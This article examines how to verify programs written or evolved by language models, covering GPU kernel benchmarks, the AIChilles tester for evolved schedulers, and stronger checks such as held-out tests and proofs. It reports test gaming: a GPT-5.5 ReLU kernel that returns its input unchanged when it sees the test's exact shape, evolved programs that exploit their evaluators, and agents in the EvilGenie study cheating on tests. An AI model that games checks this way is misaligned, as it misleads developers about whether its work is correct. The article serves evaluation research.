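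Multiplying the inputs by -1 exposed the most failures. The clearest example is ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so if all the inputs are positive, the output is identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the exact shape used in the test and, if so, returned it without calculating anything. This kernel scored a speed-up of 374 times.

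The kernel ran a proper ReLU for any other shape, so testing with Sarkar's varied shapes would probably have missed the shortcut. Testing with negative numbers exposed it at once. Similarly, a test that never changes the shape can't reveal the softmax bug at unusual lengths.

Zhang and colleagues call the ReLU shortcut deliberate because the check for the exact shape has no other obvious purpose. The model had seen the code that generates the test inputs, however, and may instead have treated that code as a description of every input the kernel would receive. The kernel is wrong either way, because negative numbers are clearly among the inputs ReLU is meant to handle.

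Other failures look like ordinary mistakes. One kernel had to calculate a variance, a measure of how widely numbers are spread. It subtracted the square of the mean from the mean of the squares, which is correct in exact arithmetic. For the numbers 100 and 102, this gives 10,202 - 10,201 = 1. But a computer that kept only four significant digits would round both to 10,200 and get 0. Real kernels keep more digits, and the rounding error was harmless on inputs between 0 and 1. When those inputs were multiplied by 3, however, the largest error in the output was 0.236. The formula is also faster than safer methods because it needs less memory traffic.

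Some kernels that used shortcuts still passed the new test. The researchers had two language models read the 453 kernels that passed and still ran faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged six of them, and a manual check confirmed that four used shortcuts. When the researchers removed the test inputs from the prompt and asked for new kernels, these four shortcuts disappeared. The kernels that only one model flagged, or neither, may include other shortcuts.

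A very large speed-up isn't proof of an error. GPT-5.5 also wrote a kernel for GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, that ran 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch and passed all four versions of the input. PyTorch used seven separate steps and stored the results after each, while the kernel did all seven in one pass.

### Memory use and a fairer baseline

Even a fast kernel with correct output may use too much memory to replace the original. Zhang and colleagues also measured peak memory, the most a kernel uses at any one time, which KernelBench's score doesn't include. Of the correct kernels from GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, 28% needed more memory than PyTorch. Such a kernel could crash a program that already uses nearly all of a processor's memory.

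Memory savings also became rarer as the tasks grew. GPT-5.5's kernels used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of the single operations but only 36% of the whole networks. One kernel by Gemini 3 Flash stored rearranged copies of a network's weights to save time later. It used 1.81 times as much memory as PyTorch and ran at about a quarter of the speed, because PyTorch's library already handled the rearrangement efficiently.

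The researchers also made the PyTorch baseline faster. Recent Nvidia processors can multiply matrices of 32-bit numbers much faster at slightly lower precision. A single line of code switches this on in PyTorch, but the usual comparison leaves it off. With the faster setting and the new correctness test, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 times to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. On chains of operations, the faster baseline caused nearly all of the drop. On single operations, the correctness test lowered the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster baseline lowered it further to 0.90.

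These averages come from one type of processor and one number format. With 16-bit numbers, where PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5's kernels averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on the chains. Language models can therefore write kernels that are correct and faster than PyTorch, but a score from the standard test can't show which kernels these are.

### How much of a real workload the kernels reach

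Agarwal and colleagues also asked how much correct kernels would speed up real programs. They first checked GPT-5.6's kernels with stricter tests. Of 56 single-operation tasks, 22 had a kernel that was both correct and faster than PyTorch, with a median speed-up of 1.235 times. The researchers then measured the share of running time that seven real workloads spend on operations such kernels could plausibly speed up, excluding operations that already have highly tuned code.

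The last column applies Amdahl's law to their figures. It gives the speed-up of the whole program if the new kernels took zero time.

| Workload | Share the kernels could reach | Upper limit on the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Running a 70-billion-parameter language model | 8.9% | 1.10 |
| Training a 14-billion-parameter language model | 16.1% | 1.19 |
| Running the same model | 16.8% | 1.20 |
| Training a recommendation model | 41.9% | 1.72 |
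| Running an image classifier | 46.1% | 1.86 |
| Training an image classifier | 55.3% | 2.24 |
| Running a recommendation model | 58.2% | 2.39 |

Results are worst for language models because these models spend most of their time on matrix multiplication and attention, which experts have already optimised. In the largest model, four matrix kernels accounted for 82.8% of the running time. Recommendation models spend much more time looking up entries in large tables, so the researchers wrote 12 new tasks of that kind. GPT-5.6 produced faster kernels for five of them, with a median speed-up of 1.552 times. The researchers estimate that such kernels would cut the recommendation model's running time by 8.6%.

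The researchers estimate savings of 1.3% to 2.5% for the language models. These figures appear to use the success rate and median speed-up from the recommendation tasks. With the lower values from KernelBench, the same calculation gives 0.6% to 1.2%, which is closer to the "roughly 1%" in the paper's summary. These are all projections, because the researchers didn't install the kernels in the full programs and time them. They also profiled each workload with only one input size on one type of processor.

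### Evolved kernels and single attempts

Of the studies discussed here, only Sakana's two projects provide direct evidence about wrong kernels from evolutionary search, because the others obtained their kernels in different ways. The two projects show that a search can find wrong kernels, keep them and report them as its best results, but they don't provide a reliable error rate.

| Study | Source of the kernels |
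|---|---|
| Sakana's two projects | Evolutionary search |
| Baronio and colleagues | A model that training rewarded for correct, fast kernels |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five independent attempts per task, without feedback |
| Agarwal and colleagues (the two softmax kernels) | Samples from a model, with no reward for speed |
| Sarkar | Correct kernels and planted bugs |

If zeros pass the softmax test, they pass whether they come from a single attempt or from the thousandth candidate in a search. But a long search may select a wrong kernel much more often, because it tests more candidates. Suppose that one in 500 candidates contains a shortcut like the one for ReLU. Five independent attempts would include at least one such kernel about 1% of the time, and 1,000 attempts would include one about 86% of the time. With an apparent speed-up of 374 times, that kernel would almost certainly be chosen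 as the fastest. A search could also copy the shortcut into later candidates.

Lange and colleagues found that showing a model its compiler errors and numerical errors helped it produce kernels that passed their tests. But Zhang and colleagues warn that if feedback during the search reveals which hidden test a kernel failed, the model can adjust the kernel to pass that test without fixing the underlying mistake.

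Newer search systems at least guard against the known flaws. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) refine each KernelBench kernel over 50 rounds. Their evaluator rejects forbidden code and prevents kernels from reusing PyTorch's output. It still compares results on randomly generated inputs, so it could miss a mistake that those inputs don't trigger.

The gap between visible and hidden success grew during the KernelBench searches described earlier, which suggests that longer searches are riskier. But the hidden failures included correct kernels that merely failed to speed up training. To measure how evolution affects correctness, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks with and without a search, then test the winning kernels on new input shapes and values. None of these studies made that comparison.

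## Evolved systems programs on workloads they were not scored on

Evidence about the winners of evolutionary searches is more direct for systems software, which schedules work and divides up resources in databases and data centres. Zhou and colleagues used their tool AIChilles to compare 30 such winners with their base programs on new inputs, looking for cases where the evolved program crashed, took much longer, used much more memory or gave a worse result.

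*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares programs that spread a language model's parts evenly over many graphics processors. An open-source program from DeepSeek took 693 milliseconds to work out a new arrangement, while an evolved program took 1.51 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. But the evaluator measured this gain on its own workload.

### Five applications and their scores

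The 30 programs come from five applications.

| Application | What the program decides | What the score rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | The order in which a database runs its transactions | A short total time for all transactions |
| Expert replication | How many copies to make of each part of a language model, and where to put them | An even load and a fast program |
| Cloudcast | The routes for copying data between cloud regions | A low transfer cost |
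| LLM-SQL | The order of a table's rows and fields before a language model reads them | Reuse of stored results and, slightly, a fast program |
| Model placement (Prism) | Which graphics processor runs each language model | Low pressure on the memory of the busiest processor |

Only two of the five scores include the program's running time, and none includes its memory use. In LLM-SQL, the score is 0.95 times the share of text that the system can reuse, plus 0.05 / (1 + running time). A slow running time can therefore lower the score by at most 0.05.

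The workloads are also small. Cheng and colleagues' transaction evaluator uses five recordings of 500 transactions each. The Cloudcast benchmark has five fixed sets of sources and destinations. Karimi and colleagues added a verifier that checks whether each Engram candidate's routes are correct, but only for those five sets.

### Four ways to be worse than the base program

AIChilles does differential testing, with the base program P as the oracle. For an input w, each program either finishes or fails, and the symbol ⊥ stands for failure. If P finishes, the tool records the quality q of its result, its running time t and its peak memory use m. The values for the evolved program P′ are q′, t′ and m′. The evolved program has a weakness if at least one valid input meets one of these conditions:

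| Type of weakness | Condition |
|---|---|
| Correctness | P′(w) = ⊥, but P(w) ≠ ⊥ |
| Time | t′ > F_t × t |
| Memory | m′ > F_m × m |
| Quality | q′ < q |

The user chooses the factors F_t and F_m. If F_t is 2, an evolved program has a time weakness when it takes more than twice as long as the base program on some input.

AIChilles searches only for inputs on which the evolved program is worse than the base program, so its results can't show how often the evolved program is better, or whether it handles inputs on which the base program fails.

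The quality condition matches the strict standard for heuristics, which a scheduler can easily violate even if it is better on average. In practice, very small losses may not count, since the researchers prompted a simpler search agent to find losses of more than 5%.

The correctness condition covers crashes and invalid results, such as a plan that leaves out a destination. *AIChilles Risk Discovery*, the project's web page, also lists time-outs. The condition doesn't require both programs to return the same output. That makes sense for schedulers, but the condition would be too weak for many other programs. On the list [1000], the flag variant of `count_distinct` crashes, so the tool would report a correctness weakness. On [-1, 999], it returns 1 instead of 2, and the tool would report a weakness only if someone had written a check that marks a wrong count as invalid or as poor quality.

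### How AIChilles finds the inputs

To find the limits on valid inputs, a parser first collects constants, default values and numbers in function calls from the evaluator's Python code. A language model agent then uses this list and the source code to give each parameter a range and identify which parameters depend on each other. In model placement, for example, every model must fit in one processor's memory. An input that breaks this rule could crash the evolved program without revealing any fault in it.

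The parser makes this step more reliable. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find the parameters without the parser, the number of parameters it found varied widely between attempts. AIChilles also runs the base program on sample inputs. If the program fails, the agent corrects the ranges, and one correction was always enough.

Still, the agent's judgment largely determines what counts as a weakness. An evaluator for `count_distinct` would contain the limits 0 and 999. AIChilles would soon find the flag variant's crash at 1000 if the agent treated those limits as an accident of the test, but it would never try 1000 if the agent took them for the intended range. The agent's instructions favour testing the wider range. For instance, it should vary the number of processors even if the original code fixes that number, unless the evaluator's calculations depend on it. Some reported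 weaknesses may therefore involve inputs that the base program can handle but no user would supply.

The search itself then works as follows, with a separate agent and a quarter of the budget for each type of weakness:

```
repeat until the budget for this type runs out:
    choose a stored input
    ask the agent to change it into several new inputs
    for each new input:
        run P' and count how often each line executes
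        skip the input if the counts match behaviour already seen
        run P on the same input and check the four conditions
        store the input if its behaviour is new or its gap is larger
```

The store is a MAP-Elites grid that holds inputs instead of programs. Each cell covers inputs with similar patterns of line counts and keeps the one with the largest gap between P′ and P. AIChilles can also start with inputs that exposed, or nearly exposed, a weakness in an earlier program for the same application.

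Zhou and colleagues use separate, specialised agents because a single agent that had found one crash tended to keep proposing similar inputs. In a test on model placement and transaction scheduling, the specialised agents found three types of weakness, while a single agent found only one.

The researchers count how often each line executes, not just which lines execute, because time and memory problems often come from repeating ordinary code too many times. The flag variant executes the same lines on a list of 10 different numbers as on a list of 1,000, so coverage is identical for both, but the line counts differ by a factor of about 100. In their comparison, using line counts revealed more distinct weaknesses than using either path coverage or the numerical distance between inputs.

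Many of the inputs found this way have the same cause, so AIChilles groups them by the function of P′ that accounts for most of the executed lines and counts each group as one distinct weakness. An agent then writes a short explanation of the cause, but it does not decide whether the weakness exists. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the agent sometimes describes a nearby symptom instead of the real cause.

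### 49 weaknesses in 30 programs

Zhou and colleagues ran three search systems, OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram, with two models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on all five applications. They tested the highest-scoring program from each of the 30 searches. AIChilles found 49 distinct weaknesses, of which 25 concerned running time, 11 memory, 7 correctness and 6 quality.

The weaknesses were unevenly spread. All six programs for model placement had at least one. The tool found none in the expert-replication program that AdaEvolve produced with GPT-5, but the transaction scheduler from the same pairing had five time weaknesses and four memory weaknesses. The base scheduler builds one schedule and considers a fixed number of transactions at each position. The evolved scheduler explores many partial schedules and stores each one it examines. Storing every beginning of one schedule with 500 transactions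 takes 1 + 2 + ... + 500 = 125,250 entries, while the schedule itself takes 500. One part of the program also resets its limit on attempts after each improvement, so it can run for a very long time.

The score rewarded only the quality of the schedule, so it did not steer the search away from any of this. The slowness may not have been hidden, however. Cheng and colleagues distinguish an online task, in which the scheduler's running time may grow only in proportion to the number of transactions, from an offline task, in which a database plans a whole batch in advance. They set no such limit on the offline task, and reported that their evolved scheduler's running time grew with the square of the number of transactions. The scores in the AIChilles experiment appear to belong to the offline task, so at least some of the time weaknesses in this application may reflect a trade-off that the task's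 designers had accepted.

Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the program is used. Suppose a base scheduler takes 0.1 seconds to plan a batch that then runs for 60 seconds, while an evolved scheduler takes 2 seconds to plan a batch that runs for 40. The evolved scheduler is 20 times slower, but the total time falls from 60.1 seconds to 42. If the database has to answer each request within milliseconds, though, 2 seconds of planning is too long.

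The number of time and memory weaknesses also depends on F_t and F_m. Zhou and colleagues don't give the values they used, so a reader can't tell whether an evolved program had to be twice or a hundred times as slow as its base program to count as having a time weakness.

The total of 49 counts distinct weaknesses and does not measure how often the programs fail. AIChilles searches for bad inputs, so its results don't show how often such inputs occur in use. A weakness that affects one input in a billion counts the same as one that affects one in ten. The total also depends on how the code is organised. A program written as one long function can have at most one distinct weakness of each type, while the same code divided into ten functions could have several.

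Only seven of the 49 weaknesses concern correctness, so at most seven of the 30 programs were found to fail on an input that the base program could handle. For readers worried mainly about wrong or missing results, this is much less alarming than the total suggests. However, a longer search or a different tool might find more correctness failures.

Comparisons between the search systems are weaker still, because Zhou and colleagues tested only one program for each combination of search system, model and application. Earlier experiments with repeated runs showed that the ranking of search systems can change with the number of runs. In this test, Engram's programs had only correctness and time weaknesses, while AdaEvolve's had all four types. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to Engram's transaction schedulers, which kept the structure of the base program, while AdaEvolve replaced the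 whole method.

### Comparison with simpler ways of testing

Zhou and colleagues gave AIChilles and four other methods six hours each and repeated every search five times. They gave every method the input ranges that AIChilles had worked out, so the comparison tests only the search for inputs. The table also gives the costs for model placement.

| Method | How it chooses inputs | Processor hours | Model cost |
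|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | Draws every value independently | 5.8 | – |
| Mutational testing | Changes the input with the largest gap so far | 6.0 | – |
| Property-based testing | Tries to break the rule that P never beats P′ | 6.7 | – |
| Single agent | Looks for all four types with one prompt | 1.2 | $10.24 |
| AIChilles | Uses four agents and line counts | 2.4 | $8.95 |

AIChilles found the most distinct weaknesses of every type. Its lead was smallest for correctness, since simple changes to an input can also cause crashes. It found up to 12 time weaknesses in transaction scheduling, while the other methods found at most three in any application and no quality weaknesses. According to Zhou and colleagues, these weaknesses often need a particular combination of values, so changing one value at a time gives no sign of progress.

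The researchers counted weaknesses by function, which favors AIChilles because its search tries to reach different parts of the code. Someone who only wants to know whether a program can crash would probably gain less from this more elaborate method. But AIChilles was quick, and for three of the five applications it found all its reported weaknesses within 20 to 30 minutes.

### A list of 8 experts and a batch of 20

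Some large language models consist partly of *experts*, sections of the network that each process only some of the text. A heavily used expert can overload the processor that holds it, so operators make several copies of it. The base program adds copies one at a time, always choosing the expert with the highest load per existing copy.

The version that AdaEvolve evolved with Claude Opus 4.6 recalculates only once per batch of up to 20 copies. This is a simplified form of the code:

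```python
best = topk(load_per_copy, min(batch_len, num_experts))
for j in range(batch_len):
    add_copy(best[j])
```

The first line lists the most heavily loaded experts, and the loop gives one copy to each. If there are 8 experts and the operator wants 288 copies in total, the list has 8 entries, at positions 0 to 7, but the loop goes through 20 positions, so it crashes at position 8. The base program handles the same input.

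The score for this application includes the program's running time, so recalculating less often can improve it. The shortcut works as long as each batch is no larger than the number of experts, so a workload that always meets this condition can't reveal the problem. Zhou and colleagues count a setup with 8 experts and an average of 36 copies of each as valid, though it may be rare in practice.

Limiting the batch to the number of experts would prevent the crash, but the program would still make worse decisions on some inputs. In this invented example, three experts start with one copy each, and there is room for three more.

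| Expert | Load | Copies, base program | Load per copy | Copies, evolved program | Load per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 4 | 22.5 | 2 | 45 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The base program gives all three copies to A, since A remains the most heavily loaded expert after each addition. The evolved program gives one copy to each expert on its list, so each copy of A handles twice as much work as under the base program. The output is valid, and there is no error message. In the researchers' tests, the loss of quality grew with the number of experts and layers in the model.

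### From 45 lines to 456

In model placement, the program assigns language models to graphics processors. Each model adds a load that depends on how many requests it receives and how quickly it must answer them. The pressure on a processor is the total load of its models divided by the memory left over for handling requests. The goal is to keep the highest pressure on any processor low.

The 45-line base program sorts the models by pressure, then puts each one on the processor with the lowest current pressure among those with enough room. For M models and G processors, this takes about M × G steps.

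Engram, using Claude Opus 4.6, turned this into a 456-line program that tries many orders and several placement rules. After each attempt, it tests whether moving or swapping models would help, for up to 25 rounds. It scored higher on the original workload, but its running time grew much faster as the researchers added processors. In a shared cluster, the program may have to run again whenever demand changes. If it takes too long, the cluster keeps using an arrangement that no longer fits.

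A short program is enough for this kind of problem. OpenEvolve's version, also evolved with Claude Opus 4.6, has only 66 lines. For each model and each processor, it checks all the other processors to find the highest pressure. With M models and G processors, this takes about M × G² steps.

| Models | Processors | Base program, M × G | OpenEvolve's version, M × G² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
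| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The program could avoid the extra factor of G by finding the two highest pressures once per model. The highest pressure among the other processors is always one of these two, so the program would make the same decisions in about M × G steps. The score didn't include running time, so it did little to steer the search toward this improvement.

OpenEvolve's version can also produce worse placements. It sorts models by pressure multiplied by size, so a model with pressure 4 and size 5 comes before one with pressure 10 and size 1. On inputs with many small, busy models, it then places the most important models in whatever room is left. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this rule suits patterns in the original workload.

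Their account of Engram's program is less consistent. After inspecting it by hand, they say it is also prone to worse placements because it accepts only moves that bring an immediate improvement. But they list no quality weakness for any Engram program in their later results, so the evidence that the program is slow is stronger than the evidence that it produces worse placements.

### Checking for weaknesses during the search

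Zhou and colleagues also tried to prevent the weaknesses, using AdaEvolve with Claude Opus 4.6. In one set of searches, they added a warning about all four types of weakness to the prompt. In another, they ran AIChilles on each new candidate for 100 iterations. If AIChilles found a weakness, they gave the candidate a penalty of -100 and gave the model the input that exposed it.

The penalty must have replaced the score rather than being subtracted from it, so the check worked as a hard gate. Scores in transaction scheduling run into the thousands, and subtraction would have left a program with a weakness and a score of 4,081 with 3,981 points, more than any sound program in the experiment.

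The table shows the results and the types of weakness that AIChilles found in the final programs. A higher score is better except for Cloudcast, where the number is a cost.

| Application | Human-designed program | AdaEvolve | With warnings | Weaknesses left | With AIChilles | Weaknesses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 | Correctness | 627.1 | None found |
| Expert replication | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 | Time | 0.153 | None found |
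| Model placement | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 | Time, quality | 21.89 | None found |
| LLM-SQL | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 | Correctness | 0.712 | None found |
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 | Time, memory | 2,832 | None found |

The original AdaEvolve scores are close to those that *AdaEvolve* reports with other models, for instance 26.26 to 26.37 for the best model-placement programs. So the researchers were not testing unusually poor results of the system.

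Even with the warnings, every final program had at least one weakness. The warnings also reduced the gain in transaction scheduling from about 50% to 17%, and in model placement from about 20% to 11%. When AIChilles was in the loop, it found no weaknesses in the final programs, but the gain fell to 3.9% in transaction scheduling and to zero in model placement. The final model placement program scored exactly the same as the human-designed one, so the search may have returned to that design.

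Some of the lost gains may have been real, because the gate rejected every candidate for which AIChilles found even one input with a worse result or a much longer running time. It would reject a scheduler that was much better on most inputs and slightly worse on a few, or one that took much longer to run but saved far more time than it added. The experiment shows how much of the gain remains under a very strict rule, but it doesn't separate gains that came from overfitting from those that came from trade-offs some users would accept.

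Expert replication is an exception, because its score rose from 0.141 to 0.153 when the researchers added the checks. The rejected inputs may have pushed the search away from shortcuts like the batch of 20 and towards a better method. The increase may also have been luck, because Zhou and colleagues give only one score for each version, and in three runs with GPT-5, AdaEvolve's scores on this task had a standard deviation of about 0.01, nearly as large as the increase. In Cloudcast, the checks did not lower the score, but AdaEvolve had not improved on the human-designed program there even without them.

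The "none found" entries are weak evidence that the repaired programs are sound, because the same tool was used both to select and to evaluate them. A candidate could survive if it failed only on inputs that AIChilles tends to miss. The model was also given the inputs that exposed earlier candidates, so it could adapt to them just as a search adapts to a fixed workload. A better check would test the final programs with a different tool, or on inputs that people chose in advance and kept out of the search.

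### How the developers responded

Zhou and colleagues sent their findings to the developers of AdaEvolve and Engram before publication. According to the paper, the developers acknowledged that if an evaluator rewards only the benchmark score, a stronger search may exploit that score more aggressively and so reveal gaps in the evaluator. This puts much of the responsibility on whoever writes the evaluator, which fits the results, because most of the weaknesses concern time and memory and most of the scores ignored both. The paper reports no objection from the developers to the individual weaknesses. AIChilles is open source, and *AIChilles Risk Discovery* links to an explorer that shows the code of both programs next to the input that exposed each weakness, so outsiders can check individual cases.

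Cheng and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AdaEvolve, had already reported programs that exploited the evaluator in three of the same applications. One expert-replication program achieved an even load by giving 97% of the experts zero weight. A model-placement program deleted the variable that held the memory limit and then ignored the resulting error. A Cloudcast program cut its cost by 90% by not sending some of the data. Besides diverse tests, the researchers recommend restricting which code the model can edit, keeping separate validation data, and penalising long programs.

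Better checks on the original workload can catch all three of these exploits, because the programs failed to do the work on the inputs that the evaluator scored. These checks can't catch the crash with 8 experts if every scored input has enough experts for a full batch. More diverse tests would reveal the crash only if they included a model with fewer than 20 experts and enough copies to fill a batch.

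## How to get stronger evidence of correctness

A search produces a fast variant that has passed the workload. Further tests can show how the variant behaves on inputs the search never used. A proof can cover every input in the intended domain, and a guard can stop the variant from running on unchecked inputs. The stronger methods usually take more work or suit fewer programs, so most developers will need a combination.

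### A held-out workload, used once

The simplest method is to set some inputs aside before the search starts and run the winning program on them afterward. The base program supplies the expected outputs, so a recording of real inputs is enough. If the winning program passes 3,000 inputs sampled at random from actual use, the 3/n bound on its failure rate is 0.1%.

The bound holds only the first time a developer uses the inputs. A developer who then repairs the winner or switches to the runner-up needs fresh inputs for the next check. Developers can divide the inputs into several batches at the start and use a new batch for each check.

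The source of the inputs matters as much as their number. Holding back inputs from a later month or a different group of users is a stronger test than holding back a random half of one recording, because both halves tend to lack the same kinds of input.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) ran into this problem in *EvilGenie*, which compares ways of catching coding agents that cheat. They gave three agents 154 hard contest problems, held back a random 30% of each problem's tests (at most ten), and left the rest where the agents could read and edit them. On three problems, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4) wrote a heuristic that was wrong in general but passed every visible and held-out test, because the tests were poorly distributed.

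Language models that read the code were better at catching such programs. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case, and Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added very little to such a judge. This evidence is limited because it contains only 12 confirmed cases, and people mainly read solutions that a test or a model had already flagged, so a cheat that no method flagged would not count as a miss.

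A model that checks for cheating also can't estimate how often a program fails. Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Ten used cheating or a rule of thumb, three were honest but too slow, and one missed an unusual case. A check for cheating should pass the last four, but someone about to install the programs would want to know about all 14. A model's review is therefore a useful addition to a held-out workload but can't replace it.

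### Generated inputs

A developer who has no suitable recordings can generate inputs. In property-based testing, the developer states a rule that the program must obey on every input, and a tool looks for an input that breaks it. With a base program available, the rule can simply be that both programs agree. This test does it for the distinct count:

```python
for _ in range(100):
    values = [random.randint(-10**9, 10**9) for _ in range(20)]
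    assert variant(values) == len(set(values))
```

The first list almost certainly exposes the flag variant. Only about one number in a million from this range lies between -1000 and 999, and any other number makes the variant crash. Tools such as the Python library Hypothesis then reduce the failing list to a simple one such as [1000], which makes the cause easier to see.

However, the crash can hide the second fault. Suppose the developer now sends every list with a number above 999 or below -1000 to the base program. The same test will pass because almost every list it generates goes to the base program, but the variant still returns 1 for [-1, 999]. A test that draws its numbers from -1000 to 999 would find this fault quickly, since about 9% of its lists contain two numbers exactly 1,000 apart.

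Testing boundary values can find such faults with few tests and without relying on luck. The code contains the number 1000, and its positions run from 0 to 999, so a tester would try numbers on either side of each limit: -1001, -1000, -1, 0, 999 and 1000. Each negative number on its own either crashes the code or gives the right count, so the tester also has to try the numbers in pairs. There are only 15 pairs, and two of them, [-1, 999] and [-1000, 0], give the wrong count.

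When the base program can't serve as the oracle, for example because it is too slow on large inputs, a variant can be tested with a *metamorphic relation*, a known link between the outputs for related inputs. The test doesn't require knowing either correct output. For instance, the distinct count must stay the same when a list is reversed or when 1 is added to every number. The flag variant wrongly returns 1 for both [-1, 999] and [999, -1], so it passes the reversal test. It fails the addition test because adding 1 to each number in [-1, 999] gives [0, 1000], on which it crashes.

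Checking a property or relation can catch only the errors that violate it. Adding the same number to every input of softmax doesn't change its output, but this is also true of the faulty kernel that calculated a separate softmax for each block of a row. Similarly, the empty list that GenProg's program returned satisfied a rule that required only sorted output.

*Mutation testing* measures how good a set of tests is by counting how many planted errors, or mutants, it catches. The table shows three planted errors in `count_distinct` and three sets of 100 random lists of 20 numbers. The results follow from the probabilities and are practically certain.

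| Planted error | Numbers from 0 to 999 | Numbers within a billion of 0 | Numbers from -10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts repeated values again | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Ignores minus signs | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Treats numbers as equal if they differ by a multiple of 1,000 | Missed | Caught | Missed |

The widest range catches only one error, because its lists almost never contain the same number twice or a number and its negative. Each range misses at least one error, but the second and third together catch all three. The developer can also tell from a missed error what kind of input to add.

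Planting 500 errors and running a one-minute test suite for each takes more than eight hours. Some planted changes don't alter the program's behaviour, so a person may have to work out why the tests didn't detect them. A high score shows only that the tests catch small planted errors, which may differ from the mistakes a language model makes.

The tests of GPU kernels with varied shapes and values also used generated inputs, and AIChilles is a more directed version of that method. If a search uses such a tool to reject candidates, the final check needs a different generator. A failure rate measured on generated inputs applies only to inputs generated the same way, and the rate on users' inputs may be much higher or lower.

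### Checking each answer instead of the program

For some tasks, checking an answer is so much easier than finding it that nobody needs to trust the program. Circle packing is a good example. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, gives the conditions for circles with centres (x, y) and radii r in a square of side 1. Every circle must lie inside the square,

r ≤ x ≤ 1 - r and r ≤ y ≤ 1 - r,

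and no two circles may overlap,

(x₁ - x₂)² + (y₁ - y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)².

Checking a packing of 27 circles with positive radii in a square takes 108 comparisons with the sides of the square and 351 between pairs of circles. A few lines of code can do all 459, regardless of how the packing was found.

An exact check makes even tiny improvements credible. According to Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026), an agent built on Claude raised the best known sum of radii for 27 circles from 2.685350 to 2.685979, a gain of 0.023%. In a timing test, noise would easily hide a gain that small. A checker that shares no code with the solver confirms this result in a fraction of a second, and Packomania, the website that keeps the records, has accepted it.

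The checker has to handle rounding carefully. If it tolerates an overlap of 0.000001 between neighbours, a solver can raise its score a little by making every circle slightly too large. Sander's checker allows no overlap, adds up the radii itself and shrinks each packing slightly to remove rounding errors.

A valid answer doesn't show what produced it, either. Sander reports ten new records for packing 101 to 114 circles, at a model cost of $27.72. But his results show that the seed solver, the program the search started from, had already beaten all ten old records. The following 14 rounds raised the total score, which also included two smaller packings, by only about 1%. So the packings are valid, but the new records aren't evidence that evolution was needed to beat the old ones.

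The same idea works for programs in everyday use. A solver for logical puzzles can return a solution that anyone can check against the conditions or, if it reports that none exists, a proof that a separate checker can verify line by line. A route planner can return its routes so that a checker can confirm the data reaches every destination. The check has to run each time the program does, and the software needs a fallback for when an answer fails. The check usually confirms that an answer is valid, but not that it is the best one.

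`count_distinct` doesn't benefit from this method. If the program returns 2, checking that number requires examining the whole list again, which is the work the variant was supposed to speed up.

### A method for all matrices, settled by 4,096 equations

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result is unusual because a finite calculation proves it correct for every input. The usual way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the result. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method at two levels multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 49. Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

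Strassen's smaller method shows why such a claim is easy to check. The top right entry of a 2 by 2 product is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. In the version given by Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, the method gets this entry by adding two of its seven products:

(a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ + a₁₁(b₁₂ - b₂₂) = a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

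The term a₁₁b₂₂ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The remaining terms give the correct formula, which holds for any numbers, so there is no need to test particular matrices.

The method for 4 by 4 matrices has the same form. For each s from 1 to 48, it multiplies a weighted sum of the entries of A by a weighted sum of the entries of B, with fixed coefficients L and R respectively. Each entry of the result is a weighted sum of the 48 products, with coefficients P. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version of the method as three tables of 48 × 16 coefficients each, with 1,072 nonzero coefficients in total.

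To check the method, take one entry α of A, one entry β of B and one entry γ of the result. The coefficient of the product A_α × B_β in that result is

L₁(α)R₁(β)P₁(γ) + L₂(α)R₂(β)P₂(γ) + ... + L₄₈(α)R₄₈(β)P₄₈(γ).

It must be 1 if the usual formula for the result contains this product, and 0 if it doesn't. With 16 choices for each of α, β and γ, there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations. The right-hand side is 1 in 64 of them and 0 in the other 4,032. If all of them hold, the method and the usual formula are the same polynomial, so they agree on every pair of matrices. A computer needs well under a million multiplications for the whole check, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding.

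The same check can also be run as a test. There are 256 pairs of matrices in which A and B each contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Running the method on these pairs produces exactly the 4,096 coefficients. Passing all 256 tests therefore proves the method correct, but only because the method is known to have this form. An arbitrary program could pass the same tests with a lookup table.

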